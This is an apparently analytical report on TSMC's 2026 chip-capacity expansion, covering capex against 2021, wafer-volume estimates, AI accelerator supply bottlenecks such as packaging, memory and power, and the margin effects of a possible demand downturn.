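D = f × (M − m)

D is the loss of gross margin in percentage points, f the overseas fabs' share of revenue, M the margin in Taiwan and m the margin overseas. Suppose overseas fabs bring in 10 percent of revenue, a share chosen only for illustration, and lower the company's margin by 3 points. Their margin must then be 30 points below Taiwan's. If the margin in Taiwan is 70 percent, the margin overseas is 40 percent, so wafers that sell for $100 cost $60 to make overseas and $30 in Taiwan.

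The formula also helps explain why TSMC expects the effect to grow. If the overseas share rose from 10 to 13 percent of revenue and the 30-point difference stayed the same, the loss would grow from 3 points to about 4. The overseas fabs could therefore reduce the company's margin more even if their efficiency held steady or improved somewhat.

TSMC has said its overseas costs are higher because the fabs are smaller, the supply chain is more expensive and the local industry is less developed. A new fab also carries the full depreciation of its equipment while it is still making few wafers. Depreciation per wafer should fall as production rises, but labor and materials will probably still cost more than in Taiwan.

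So far, TSMC can easily afford the difference. Its gross margin rose to 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026 despite the overseas fabs. It expected the 2-nanometer ramp to lower its margin by 3 to 4 points in the second half of the year, the same reduction it expects from the later stages of overseas production. But a new node usually becomes more profitable within a few years, while TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its margin more over time.

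### Texas and Terafab

TSMC has reportedly also studied sites in Texas. GeekRadar describes a proposed plant there as a separate project that needs its own approvals. If TSMC's $265 billion is only for Arizona, as the company told Reuters, a Texas plant would need more money. The plant would also come too late for the current shortage. On Wei's timeline, a fab started in early 2027 would begin production in 2029 or 2030 and reach full output between 2030 and 2032.

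Press reports have also mentioned talks over Terafab, Elon Musk's project for a very large chip factory, but none of the new 3-nanometer fabs depends on it. On TSMC's July call, Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan treated Terafab as a possible competitor but acknowledged that there was "no shortcut" for a newcomer. Wei said on the same call that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. Musk could shorten this by licensing a finished process from an established chipmaker, but he would still have to build, equip and staff the fab.

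## How large is the expansion by historical standards?

TSMC's expansion is the largest in its history in dollars and in the number of sites under construction. The expansion that began in 2021 was larger relative to sales. TSMC spent 53 percent of its revenue on factories and equipment that year, compared with a planned 34 to 36 percent in 2026. Wafer production at 3 nanometers is growing faster than 5-nanometer production did at the same age, but 180,000 wafers a month may be no more than TSMC's 5-nanometer lines already make.

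### Who called it unprecedented

It was mainly journalists and TSMC who described the expansion as unprecedented. In *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, a June 10 article about advanced packaging and the 2-nanometer ramp at several fabs, Shilov (2026) called the company's capacity plan unprecedented.

Cliff Hou, a TSMC senior vice president who helps oversee operations, gave a more specific comparison on September 2 at the trade fair Semicon Taiwan. *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로* (Park, 2026) reports that TSMC was building or expanding 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad, up from four or five at a time in the past. Its forecast of quarterly equipment purchases had also risen, to 1.25 times its December 2025 level in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.9 times in July. Hou said the company had seen nothing like the size and speed of this demand in 30 years. The next day, the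 Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn called the expansion historic in a headline that cited the equipment figures.

Wei said on the October 15 earnings call that TSMC was expanding at an unprecedented pace. Press accounts differ on the number he cited. The summary at the top of Zhang's article gives nearly 25 projects, but the transcript below it gives nearly 20 fabs, as does Zheng's article. The lower number is almost certainly right, because both articles list 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere, for a total of 18 or 19.

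### The budget in dollars

TSMC twice raised its 2026 budget for factories and equipment, known as capital expenditure (capex), within six months. In January it planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion. In April it said the total would be closer to $56 billion, and in July it raised the range to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company kept that range in October.

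Even the January budget would have set a record. Wallstreetcn's *"Capacity is very tight"! Taiwan Semiconductor's performance guidance exceeds expectations* (2026) put the upper end of that budget 37 percent above the $40.9 billion that TSMC spent in 2025. The current range is 47 to 56 percent above 2025 spending.

TSMC's 2026 budget is about 60 percent of the $101 billion it spent in the three years from 2023 to 2025. The 2021 expansion was larger relative to earlier spending. TSMC spent $30.0 billion that year, about 70 percent of its total for the previous three years and 74 percent more than in 2020.

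Only part of the budget is for 3-nanometer production. On the July call, TSMC allocated 70 to 80 percent of the budget, or $42 billion to $51 billion, to advanced processes. That share also covers 2-nanometer fabs and preparations for later nodes, and TSMC does not publish a figure for each node. Another 10 to 20 percent is for packaging, testing, masks and other items, and about 10 percent is for specialty technologies.

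TSMC spent $15.7 billion in the second quarter and $13.8 billion in the third, which leaves $30.5 billion to $34.5 billion of its annual budget for the first and fourth quarters together. If it spent no more in the first quarter than in the second, it has to spend at least $14.8 billion in the fourth to reach the lower end of the budget.

### Compared with sales, 2021 was heavier

TSMC announced its last big expansion in April 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage. It planned to invest $100 billion over three years and spent $97 billion. The table compares that period with the current one, using the company's annual results.

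| Year | Capex | Change from previous year | Revenue | Capex as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $17.2 billion | | $45.5 billion | 38% |
| 2021 | $30.0 billion | +74% | $56.8 billion | 53% |
| 2022 | $36.3 billion | +21% | $75.9 billion | 48% |
| 2023 | $30.4 billion | −16% | $69.3 billion | 44% |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | −2% | $90.1 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | +37% | $122.4 billion | 33% |
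| 2026 | $60 billion to $64 billion (budget) | +47% to +56% | About $176 billion | 34% to 36% |

TSMC would have to spend about $93 billion on capital investment in 2026 to match the share of revenue it invested in 2021. The 2026 revenue figure combines TSMC's results for the first three quarters with the midpoint of its fourth-quarter forecast.

Unusually fast revenue growth in 2026 makes that year's spending look smaller in this comparison. The previous year's revenue is a better measure of the company's size when it made its plans. As a share of the previous year's revenue, capex was 66 percent in 2021 and will be 49 to 52 percent in 2026. This narrows the gap between the two years, but the 2021 share is still clearly higher.

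TSMC is also financing the current expansion more easily than it financed its spending in 2021. In the second and third quarters of 2026, it spent NT$939 billion on capex, or 55 percent of the NT$1,703 billion in cash that its operations generated. In 2021, it spent about three quarters of its operating cash flow on capex.

The burden is lighter mainly because TSMC earns much more per wafer. Its average revenue per wafer, across all nodes, more than doubled from about $4,000 in 2021 to about $8,600 in the first quarter of 2026. Capex per wafer shipped will have risen by about three quarters, from about $2,100 in 2021 to about $3,700 in 2026, if TSMC ships wafers all year at the first-quarter rate. Much of the revenue depends on AI customers continuing to pay high prices for the newest nodes.

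### How much of the increase is higher prices?

When an analyst asked in July why the budget had grown, Wei named rising demand first and higher tool prices second, without giving a percentage.

Price increases alone probably can't explain the July revision. The midpoint of the new range, $62 billion, is 11 percent above the $56 billion TSMC indicated in April. TSMC had already spent part of the budget at earlier prices, so to account for the whole increase, prices for the remaining purchases would have had to rise by considerably more than 11 percent within a few months.

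Inflation of 10 percent would not change the comparison with 2025 very much. At that rate, $62 billion in 2026 would buy what $56.4 billion bought the year before, so real spending would still be up by 38 percent.

Inflation matters more over a longer period. US consumer prices have risen by roughly a fifth since 2021, so that year's $30 billion is worth about $36 billion today. TSMC's spending has grown to about 1.7 times its 2021 level in real terms, compared with 2.1 times in nominal dollars. Capacity has grown less than this, because fabs abroad cost more than fabs in Taiwan and newer nodes need more equipment for each wafer. The ratio of capex to revenue avoids the inflation part of the problem, since both amounts are in the same year's dollars.

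### Compared with earlier ramps in wafers

TSMC has never published a wafer count for its 5-nanometer node, but the node's revenue gives a rough idea of its volume. That revenue was highest in the second quarter of 2026, at up to $13.3 billion. The table assumes, as before, that wafers account for 85 percent of total revenue.

| Assumed price of a 5-nanometer wafer | Wafers shipped per month, second quarter of 2026 |
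|---|---|
| $16,500 (SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2021) | 228,000 |
| $18,000 | 209,000 |
| $20,000 | 188,000 |
| $22,000 | 171,000 |

TSMC's 5-nanometer shipments exceeded 180,000 wafers a month unless the average wafer price had risen to about $21,000, or 27 percent above the 2021 estimate. A price that high is possible after several years of increases. Monthly volumes at the two nodes are probably close, so reaching 180,000 wafers at 3 nanometers would not clearly be a record for a single node.

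TSMC's 3-nanometer volume has probably grown faster than its 5-nanometer volume did. In the first quarter of 2024, almost four years after 5-nanometer production began, the 5-nanometer node brought in at most $7.0 billion, or about 120,000 wafers a month at $16,500 per wafer. The 3-nanometer node reached the same age in the third quarter of 2026, when TSMC probably shipped between 152,000 and 175,000 wafers a month. By this estimate, 3-nanometer volume was 27 to 46 percent higher. If 5-nanometer wafers sold for more than $16,500 in 2024, the gap would be larger.

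Most of that lead must have come late, because the 3-nanometer node started slowly. It made up 6 percent of wafer revenue in 2023, its first full year, or at most $4.2 billion. The 5-nanometer node made up 8 percent in 2020, or at most $3.6 billion, even though production began only in the second quarter. If a 3-nanometer wafer cost $20,000 in 2023, TSMC shipped about 180,000 of them that year, compared with about 190,000 5-nanometer wafers in 2020.

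TSMC expects first-year output from its 2-nanometer node to be 45 percent higher than that of its 3-nanometer node. This is less impressive than it sounds because the 3-nanometer node had a weak first year. On the same assumptions, the 2-nanometer node would produce about 260,000 wafers in its first year, or just over 20,000 a month on average.

The target looks realistic. At $30,000 per wafer, TSMC's 2-nanometer revenue in the second and third quarters of 2026 corresponds to about 140,000 wafers. Shipping another 120,000 in the fourth quarter would mean 40,000 a month, only slightly more than the third quarter's monthly average of about 35,000.

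Dong reports in *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片* that Hou told customers five 2-nanometer fabs were ramping in the same year, two in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung. TSMC had never done this before. Dong also cites a September 28 Economic Daily News report that 2-nanometer capacity would reach 120,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from earlier estimates of 90,000 to 100,000. The article says this would meet the 2027 target two years early, but the end of 2026 is at most one year ahead of a 2027 target.

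Two weeks earlier, *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (Jung, 2026) had relayed a lower estimate from another Taiwanese newspaper, United Daily News, which put 2-nanometer production at 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 110,000 by mid-2027. Although the two newspapers belong to the same media group, their figures differ by 30,000 wafers, which shows how uncertain such numbers are.

Jung and Dong agree more closely on 3 nanometers, where both expect about 180,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. Jung reports 210,000 by mid-2027, based on plans that TSMC had reportedly shared with suppliers, and Dong gives an optimistic estimate of 200,000 to 210,000 for 2027. TSMC was at 120,000 to 130,000 at the end of 2025, so reaching 210,000 by mid-2027 would mean growth of about 70 percent in a year and a half.

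Dong treats 25 percent a year from 2022 to 2027 as the growth rate for the 3-nanometer node alone, rather than for the 3- and 5-nanometer nodes combined. That can't be right, because reaching 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 at that rate would require starting from about 66,000 in 2022, when 3-nanometer production had barely begun.

Across all nodes, TSMC's output has grown far less than its spending. It shipped 15.3 million wafers in 2022 and 15.0 million in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it shipped at an annual rate of 16.7 million, 9 percent above 2022. Over the same period, annual capex has risen by about 70 percent. The expansion is mostly a shift toward newer nodes, whose wafers require more equipment to make and sell for much more.

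### The number of sites

By Hou's count, TSMC is building about four times as many fabs at once as it used to. Such counts are inexact. The 13 sites in Taiwan include advanced packaging plants, which usually cost much less than fabs for the newest chips, and some are expansions of existing sites. TSMC also tends to count each phase of a large fab separately. Hou's figure of four or five for the past may not include the same kinds of projects.

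The timing is also unclear. In July, Wei said TSMC was building the 13 sites in Taiwan "over the next several years," so work on some of them may start later. If TSMC starts 18 or 19 projects evenly over four years, and each takes two to three years to build, between 9 and 14 would be under construction at any time. The four-year period is only an illustration, but even on this cautious reading TSMC has about twice as many projects underway as before.

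Spending has risen less than the number of sites. In 2021, $30 billion spread over four or five sites would have been $6 billion to $7.5 billion per site. In 2026, $62 billion spread over 18 or 19 sites is about $3.3 billion to $3.4 billion each. Packaging plants account for part of the difference. The rest is probably because many of the new sites are still at an early stage, and equipment, which costs much more than the building, comes later. If so, TSMC has yet to pay for most of the equipment these fabs will need.

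Hou's equipment forecast fits this explanation. It rose by 90 percent between December and July, while the midpoint of the 2026 budget rose by only 15 percent, from $54 billion to $62 billion. Equipment that TSMC orders in 2026 often arrives in 2027 or later, so much of the increase would show up in later budgets. Higher prices may also explain some of the increase, if the forecast measures cost and not the number of machines.

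Labor, rather than money, may limit the pace of construction. Hou said that skilled construction workers are hard to find and that even this many projects would not keep up with demand.

### Forecasts for 2027

TSMC has not given a capital spending figure for 2027. The bank forecasts that Bloomberg reported and Zhang relayed on October 15, 2026 are all for another record.

| Forecast for 2027, as of October 15, 2026 | Capex | Increase over the midpoint of the 2026 budget |
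|---|---|---|
| Average of Bloomberg's survey | $75 billion | 21% |
| Goldman Sachs | $85 billion | 37% |
| UBS | $90 billion | 45% |

The average had been rising, according to Zhang. It may lag behind the newest estimates because such surveys often include forecasts that analysts have not updated recently.

In July, UBS analyst Sunny Lin asked whether TSMC would publish a three-year spending figure as it had in 2021. Huang declined, but said that capex over the next three years would be "even more significantly higher" than over the past three. Capex could far exceed the past total without growing after 2026. If TSMC spent $60 billion a year from 2026 to 2028, the total would be $180 billion, 78 percent more than the $101 billion of the previous three years. If it spent $62 billion in 2026 and the survey's $75 billion in each of the next two years, the total would be $212 billion, more than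 double the previous total.

Even if capex reached the $90 billion that UBS forecasts for 2027, it would match 2021's 53 percent of revenue only if revenue fell to about $170 billion, slightly below the 2026 level. To keep the ratio at 35 percent, TSMC would need revenue of about $257 billion, or 46 percent growth, roughly the pace it expects for 2026. If capex matched the survey average of $75 billion, 22 percent growth would be enough.

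## Has the extra output eased the shortage of AI chips?

TSMC's faster ramp had not ended the shortage of AI chips by early December 2026, and had barely had time to affect it. Wafers that entered production in August were just coming out of the fab, and their dies still needed packaging and testing. In October TSMC said demand still far exceeded supply and that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Packaging also limited the number of finished accelerators in 2026, and memory could become the next constraint.

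### The gap between supply and demand

TSMC has never published a figure for the gap. Its statements and revenue forecasts give only a rough idea of how it developed.

| Date in 2026 | What TSMC said about supply | Forecast revenue growth for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 | Very tight, and likely to stay so | Above 30% |
| June 4 | "A little bit tight" | No new forecast |
| July 16 | "A very big gap" | Slightly above 40% |
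| October 15 | Gap still large, direction unclear | About 44% |

Wei's June wording is the mildest, but he probably did not mean that supply had improved. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that in the same remarks, made at the annual shareholder meeting, he called that year's growth in demand "insane" and said TSMC was trying not to become the bottleneck.

On TSMC's July call, Deutsche Bank analyst Robert Sanders said analysts assumed demand at 3 nanometers and below was 30 to 50 percent higher than TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei said the company had no number to share.

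The next table applies that range to the 3-nanometer node alone, starting from 150,000 wafers a month.

| | Demand 30% above supply | Demand 50% above supply |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers that customers want per month | 195,000 | 225,000 |
| Shortfall at 150,000 wafers | 45,000 | 75,000 |
| Shortfall at 180,000 wafers, same demand | 15,000 | 45,000 |
| Shortfall at 180,000 wafers, demand up 20% | 54,000 | 90,000 |

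If demand had not changed, the ramp would have closed between 40 and 67 percent of the shortfall. If demand grew by 20 percent along with supply, the shortfall would be larger in wafers than before.

Demand kept growing. TSMC's October forecast implies about $17 billion more revenue in 2026 than the minimum it forecast in April. The company sells nearly everything it can make at its newest nodes, so much of that increase must come from higher output or higher prices. TSMC therefore supplied more than it planned in spring and still reported a large gap between supply and demand.

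Accounts of the October call differ on the outlook for supply. According to Zheng, Wei said customers were still raising their requests and that he could not judge whether the gap would widen or narrow. The South Korean news site iNews24 reported that TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. The two accounts may be compatible, since Wei could expect supply to be tighter in 2027 without knowing how the gap will change over several years.

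Customers' requests may overstate what they need. In July, Wei said he believed each customer was telling the truth, but that all the truths added together were "not a truth." iNews24 reported that by October, TSMC's own estimate of demand exceeded supply even after the company considered cloud providers' spending, finances, construction and power supply. Inflated orders are therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, although outsiders cannot check the estimate.

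### Why more wafers need not mean as many more accelerators

A finished accelerator needs dies, a package, memory, time on a test machine and a powered place in a data center. The number that customers can put into service each month is limited by whichever of these is scarcest:

A = min(W × k, P, M / m, T, D)

W is the number of wafers, and k is the number of accelerators that the dies on one wafer can supply. P is the number of accelerators that the packaging lines can assemble. M is the number of memory stacks available, and m is the number each accelerator needs. T is the number of accelerators that the testers can check, and D is the number that data centers can power. More wafers raise A only while kW is the smallest term.

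**Packaging.** In March, Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS packaging as limited but easing. They said TSMC planned its packaging capacity around the supply of 3-nanometer wafers, because packaging lines without dies would stand idle. In April, Wei said packaging was also very tight and that TSMC was working with outside packaging companies. By July, he said it was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth."

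The change is consistent with how TSMC plans. If the company had sized its packaging lines for 150,000 wafers a month and then found ways to make more wafers, it would have lacked the capacity to package all the additional dies. TSMC has not confirmed this explanation.

Packages are also getting larger. According to Zhang, Wei said in October that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the area that a scanner can print in one exposure, and was developing packages of 9 and 14 times that area. One exposure covers 860 square millimeters, so a package of the current size takes up 4,300 square millimeters. Ignoring losses at the edge, a 300-millimeter wafer has room for at most 16 packages of the current size, or 9 of the next size. At the next size, TSMC would need almost twice as many packaging wafers for the same number of accelerators.

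High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation arriving in 2026. Newer accelerators also need more HBM. They put the increase at 50 percent both from Blackwell to Rubin and from AMD's MI350 to its MI400.

Their figures imply total HBM demand of about 35 billion gigabits in 2026. At SemiAnalysis's ratio of 6.4 Rubin GPUs per wafer, 30,000 more wafers a month would supply 2.3 million GPUs a year. Each GPU uses 288 gigabytes of HBM, so together they would need 5.3 billion gigabits, or 15 percent of that demand.

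Weak sales of phones and PCs would free some memory, but probably not enough. Chiam and colleagues estimated that a 10 percent cut in shipments of consumer devices would free 11.1 billion gigabits of ordinary memory. HBM requires three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the same capacity could produce enough HBM for 1.2 million to 1.6 million Rubin GPUs. Memory makers had probably already planned for a decline of this size.

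Memory makers also had less reason than before to switch production to HBM. Prices of ordinary memory had risen so much that its profit margins were close to those on HBM, or higher. AI companies would probably have to pay more than their existing contract prices to get additional HBM.

On TSMC's July call, Wei said that some customers' products needed more testers and that these machines were in short supply. The company gave no number. The part of its 2026 budget that covers testers, packaging and masks comes to between $6 billion and $12.8 billion.

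Testing matters more as packages grow, because one bad die can ruin all the parts around it. If 5 percent of packaged compute dies are faulty, almost 10 percent of packages with two compute dies will fail, and the memory in them will be lost too. Manufacturers can prevent this by testing each die more thoroughly before packaging, but that takes more machine time.

**Data center power.** Chiam and colleagues listed power among the constraints of earlier years and wrote in March that the industry had entered a "silicon shortage phase." Wei said in July that TSMC tracked the progress of data center buildings and racks so that its chips would not end up in storage. According to Zhang, Wei said in October that the company had sent its own teams to check construction and power supply in the United States, and that the results were good.

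If, for illustration, each Rubin GPU needed 3 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the other equipment, the 2.3 million GPUs would need about 7 gigawatts, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors. Cloud companies could have enough power for the chips they expect in 2027 but not for many more.

The evidence on which limit was tightest changes over the year.

| Date in 2026 | Tightest limit | Evidence |
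|---|---|---|
| March | 3-nanometer wafers | Chiam and colleagues called wafers the main bottleneck and expected memory to be next |
| April | Probably wafers | A JPMorgan analyst said customers named wafers as the biggest constraint |
| July | Probably packaging | Wei said it limited customers' growth |
| September | Wafers or packaging | Chen described both as tight |
| October | Unclear, but probably not power | TSMC's checks of US data centers went well |

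Wei made the July remark when asked about a rival's packaging technology, so he may have been thinking of particular customers. Later in the call he said packaging was still in short supply and "the gap is bigger," which seems to mean bigger than for wafers. If so, some of the 3-nanometer wafers TSMC added in summer may have had to wait for packaging.

### Prices and margins

In June, TechNode reported an increase of up to 15 percent in 3-nanometer prices, citing supply chain sources. TSMC has not confirmed the increase, and its third-quarter results are consistent with one but do not prove it.

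TSMC's gross margin fell from 67.7 percent in the second quarter to 66.4 percent in the third, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributed to higher shipments of 2-nanometer chips. TSMC had expected the 2-nanometer ramp to lower the margin by 3 to 4 percentage points, so other factors offset roughly 2 to 3 points of that.

A price increase could account for about half of that. If 3-nanometer wafers brought in 28 percent of total revenue and all customers paid 15 percent more for them, this would have raised the company's gross margin by about 1.3 points. But TSMC also credits higher productivity, and a slightly weaker Taiwan dollar helped.

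A uniform price increase seems unlikely. In October, Wei said that wafer prices vary by production site and technology, according to *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 三立新聞網. "Up to 15 percent" could describe the increase for a few customers buying one variant.

In their prepared remarks in October, neither Huang nor Wei said whether the gross margin on 3-nanometer wafers had passed the company average, as TSMC had forecast for the second half of the year. The 2-nanometer ramp lowers that average, so the 3-nanometer margin can pass it more easily than the forecast suggests. A price increase would also help. If the 3-nanometer margin had been 63 percent, raising prices by 15 percent at constant cost would have increased it to about 68 percent.

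The margin could rise further from 2027, when TSMC will have fully depreciated its earliest 3-nanometer equipment. Huang gave no figure but said margins on earlier nodes were generally very high once their equipment was fully depreciated.

TSMC's prices are a poor measure of the shortage because the company chooses not to raise them until demand matches supply. Memory makers, by contrast, have charged much more for scarce products. On TSMC's July call, Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin. The shortage was clearer in the prices users paid for computing power. In March, Chiam and colleagues reported that rental prices were rising even for Hopper GPUs, which were almost two generations old. SemiAnalysis had asked every specialist cloud provider it knew for a small cluster and found that customers had already booked everything.

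### Samsung, Intel and the move to 2 nanometers

Some customers have given work to Samsung. It shares production of Tesla's AI chips with TSMC and makes the LPU, a chip that Nvidia recently added to its Vera Rubin systems. On TSMC's April call, Needham analyst Charles Shi pointed out that Nvidia got the LPU by acquiring a business, and that the chip was at Samsung for historical reasons. The LPU is therefore weak evidence that the shortage drove Nvidia away from TSMC. Wei said TSMC was already working with the customer on the next generation.

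There is stronger evidence of companies turning to Intel for packaging than for wafers. Chiam and colleagues thought the US government's support for Intel gave American companies a political reason to order from it, but named no large order for 3-nanometer-class wafers. They reported that Amazon and Google were adopting Intel's EMIB packaging to different degrees for their Trainium and TPU chips.

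EMIB connects neighboring dies through small silicon bridges set into the package's base. CoWoS places the dies on a larger layer that carries the connections between them. EMIB-T, a newer version of EMIB, adds vertical connections through the bridges to help deliver power to the dies. A customer can use either version of EMIB with dies from TSMC, without moving its chip to another company's manufacturing process.

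This is why Wei welcomed EMIB-T in July. He said more packaging elsewhere would help TSMC sell wafers, which make up most of its business. When a Bank of America analyst asked whether Intel could use packaging to win wafer orders too, Wei replied that the two businesses were different. His answer makes commercial sense while packaging is short, because customers can't use a die that nobody can package, though it would make less sense if TSMC had idle packaging lines.

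Switching foundries takes much longer. Wei estimates that it takes about five years to learn the new technology, make test chips, prepare capacity with the manufacturer and ramp up production. TSMC benefits if customers believe this, and the estimate may be too high for a company that already works with both foundries. But even a switch that took two or three years would come too late to ease the 2026 shortage.

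TSMC may also get capacity from a potential rival, Musk's Terafab project. According to Zhang, Wei said in October that the company was discussing whether it could use capacity there, but he insisted that TSMC would have to operate any such plant. Wei also said TSMC did not intend to leave business to others, which sounds less relaxed than his July answer about EMIB-T. Chen's sources noticed a similar change in tone.

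Apple and AMD are moving some of their chips to TSMC's 2-nanometer process, which keeps them as TSMC customers and frees 3-nanometer wafers for others. But 2-nanometer capacity was also in short supply in September, so each customer that moves adds to that shortage. TSMC expects annual 2-nanometer capacity to more than double in 2027, which should make the move easier, particularly for phone makers.

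### From August to December 2026

TSMC's monthly revenue set another record in August, rising more than 53 percent from a year earlier. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC posts record monthly revenue for August on strong AI demand* (2026) credits both AI demand and new smartphones. The wafers shipped that month had probably entered production around April, so the record can't be used to judge the ramp to 180,000.

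TSMC's fourth-quarter forecast works out to revenue of about NT$565 billion a month, compared with NT$498 billion in the third quarter. Reaching it would show that supply was still growing across all nodes, but not that it was catching up with demand.

The lag is longer for accelerators than for wafers. If we also assume that packaging and testing take another month, a wafer started at the beginning of August yields finished accelerators in early January 2027. Wafers started in early October, when starts should have reached 180,000 a month, yield accelerators in early March. Server makers then have to build them into systems.

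In March, Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its 3-nanometer lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and still fall short of demand for the next two years. The first of the new 3-nanometer fabs will start production within that period but add few wafers in 2027. In July, Wei said he expected demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, although he was not sure whether it would dip before then.

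## What happens if demand falls short of the plans?

TSMC would have to keep paying for machines that it could not fill, so its profit would fall faster than its sales. If utilization dropped from 100 to 80 percent, each wafer would cost roughly a fifth more to make. TSMC's accounts showed no sign of such a drop by early December 2026. Demand could shrink somewhat before any 3-nanometer machine stood idle, but each new fab reduces that margin. TSMC could comfortably survive a downturn like the one in 2023, although AI now brings in so much of its revenue that no other market could replace a large loss of AI sales.

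### How TSMC decides how much to build

A fab takes three to five years to reach full output, so TSMC has to build for demand it can only forecast. On TSMC's July call, Wei said the company assesses demand bottom-up and top-down. A bottom-up forecast usually adds up what each customer expects to order, while a top-down forecast starts from the size of the whole market. TSMC collects its customers' product plans for several years ahead and talks to the cloud companies that buy the finished chips. By January 2026, cloud companies were asking TSMC directly for capacity, according to the trade publication Manufacturing Dive.

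In July, Wei said that his customers' honest forecasts did not add up to the truth, and explained that a chief executive's job is to be aggressive. Competition alone can also inflate the total. Suppose cloud companies will buy 10 million accelerators in a year, and three chip designers expect to sell them 7 million, 3 million and 2 million. Each forecast may be reasonable, but they add up to 12 million. A foundry that built enough capacity for all three would leave a sixth of it idle.

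TSMC therefore makes its own estimate, which Wei admitted "might not be correct." The estimate draws partly on the company's checks on data center construction. According to Zhang, Wei said in October that cloud companies were well prepared.

Other evidence is less reassuring. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026) cites a June report that builders had started only half of the US data centers due to open in 2026. On TSMC's fourth-quarter earnings call in January, management said that the main cloud companies had planned their power supply five to six years earlier, according to Statementdog's summary and transcript, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Plans from 2020 or 2021 predate ChatGPT, so they can hardly have covered all the power that AI data centers need now.

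TSMC's revenue forecasts have been both too low and too high, even over a single year. In January 2026 it expected revenue to grow by nearly 30 percent that year, but by October it expected about 44 percent. In January 2023 it expected slight growth, but revenue fell by 9 percent.

The new 3-nanometer fabs depend on a much longer forecast. Wei expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but did not rule out a dip before then. The fabs in Tainan and Kumamoto should reach full output between 2028 and 2030, so a dip in those years would come when TSMC had the most new capacity to fill.

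### How a shortfall would reach the accounts

Orders can fall faster than sales of the finished product. Suppose a company sells 100,000 accelerators a month and keeps two months' worth in stock. If its sales fall by 10 percent, it needs 180,000 in stock instead of 200,000. To use up the extra 20,000 within three months, it cuts its orders to about 83,000 a month, a fall of 17 percent.

TSMC would start fewer wafers soon afterwards, but its revenue would hold up for about four months while it finished the wafers already in production. Then shipments would fall, and the cost of each wafer would rise. Most of a fab's costs are fixed, meaning that they stay the same however many wafers it makes. The largest is depreciation, which spreads the purchase price of the equipment over several years. Materials and some of the power are variable costs. The cost per wafer is

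c = F / u + V

where F is the fixed cost per wafer at full utilization, u the utilization and V the variable cost per wafer.

TSMC does not publish F or V for any node. The table assumes that a 3-nanometer wafer sells for $25,000 and costs $8,000 to make at full utilization, of which $6,000 is fixed.

| Utilization | Cost per wafer | Gross margin | Change in gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8,000 | 68% | |
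| 90% | $8,667 | 65% | −14% |
| 80% | $9,500 | 62% | −27% |
| 60% | $12,000 | 52% | −54% |

At 80 percent utilization, a wafer costs 19 percent more than at full utilization. The increase would be 12.5 percent if only half of the cost were fixed, and 22.5 percent if 90 percent were fixed.

If TSMC's 3-nanometer lines had a capacity of 180,000 wafers a month and ran at 80 percent utilization, 36,000 wafers of monthly capacity would go unused. TSMC would lose about $2.5 billion of gross profit a quarter, or 8 percent of the company's total for the third quarter of 2026. If output fell back to 150,000 wafers a month, the level reported for the first half of the year, utilization would be 83 percent.

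Cutting prices would do little to fill idle capacity. A wafer costs $25,000 and yields between 6.4 and 19 accelerators, so the silicon costs roughly $1,300 to $3,900 per accelerator. A 20 percent discount would save the customer less than $800 on a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. At 80 percent utilization, it would lower TSMC's margin from 62 to 52.5 percent.

New fabs are the most expensive to leave idle, because TSMC has depreciated little of their equipment. *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips* (Stan, 2026) estimates that each fab on a possible Texas site would cost at least $20 billion. If equipment accounted for $15 billion of that and TSMC depreciated it over five years, depreciation would be $3 billion a year even if the fab made nothing.

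### The downturn of 2022 and 2023

TSMC's last downturn began when people bought fewer phones and PCs after the pandemic, and chip companies had too much stock. TSMC had planned to spend $40 billion to $44 billion on factories and equipment in 2022, but in October it lowered the budget to about $36 billion. It attributed half of the cut to a weaker outlook and half to late equipment deliveries. Measured from the lower end of the original range, weaker demand accounted for only about $2 billion of the cut.

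| | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers shipped | 15.3 million | 12.0 million | −22% |
| Revenue | $75.9 billion | $69.3 billion | −9% |
| Gross margin | 59.6% | 54.4% | −5.2 points |
| Capex | $36.3 billion | $30.4 billion | −16% |

The fall in margin is close to what the simple formula gives for a drop of about 20 percent in utilization. The match is partly luck, because in 2023 higher prices raised the margin and the new 3-nanometer lines lowered it.

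The 7-nanometer lines were affected most. Their revenue fell by about half, from at most $5.4 billion in the second quarter of 2022 to at most $2.8 billion in the third quarter of 2023. Wei described the weakness as cyclical and expected demand to return. It returned slowly, and 7-nanometer revenue was $4.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, still below its level of four years earlier.

At the same time, TSMC was paying for the 3-nanometer node, which brought in little money in its first full year. In October 2025, TSMC still didn't expect the node's margin to reach the company average until 2026, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. The 2-nanometer node would have the same effect if a downturn came during its ramp.

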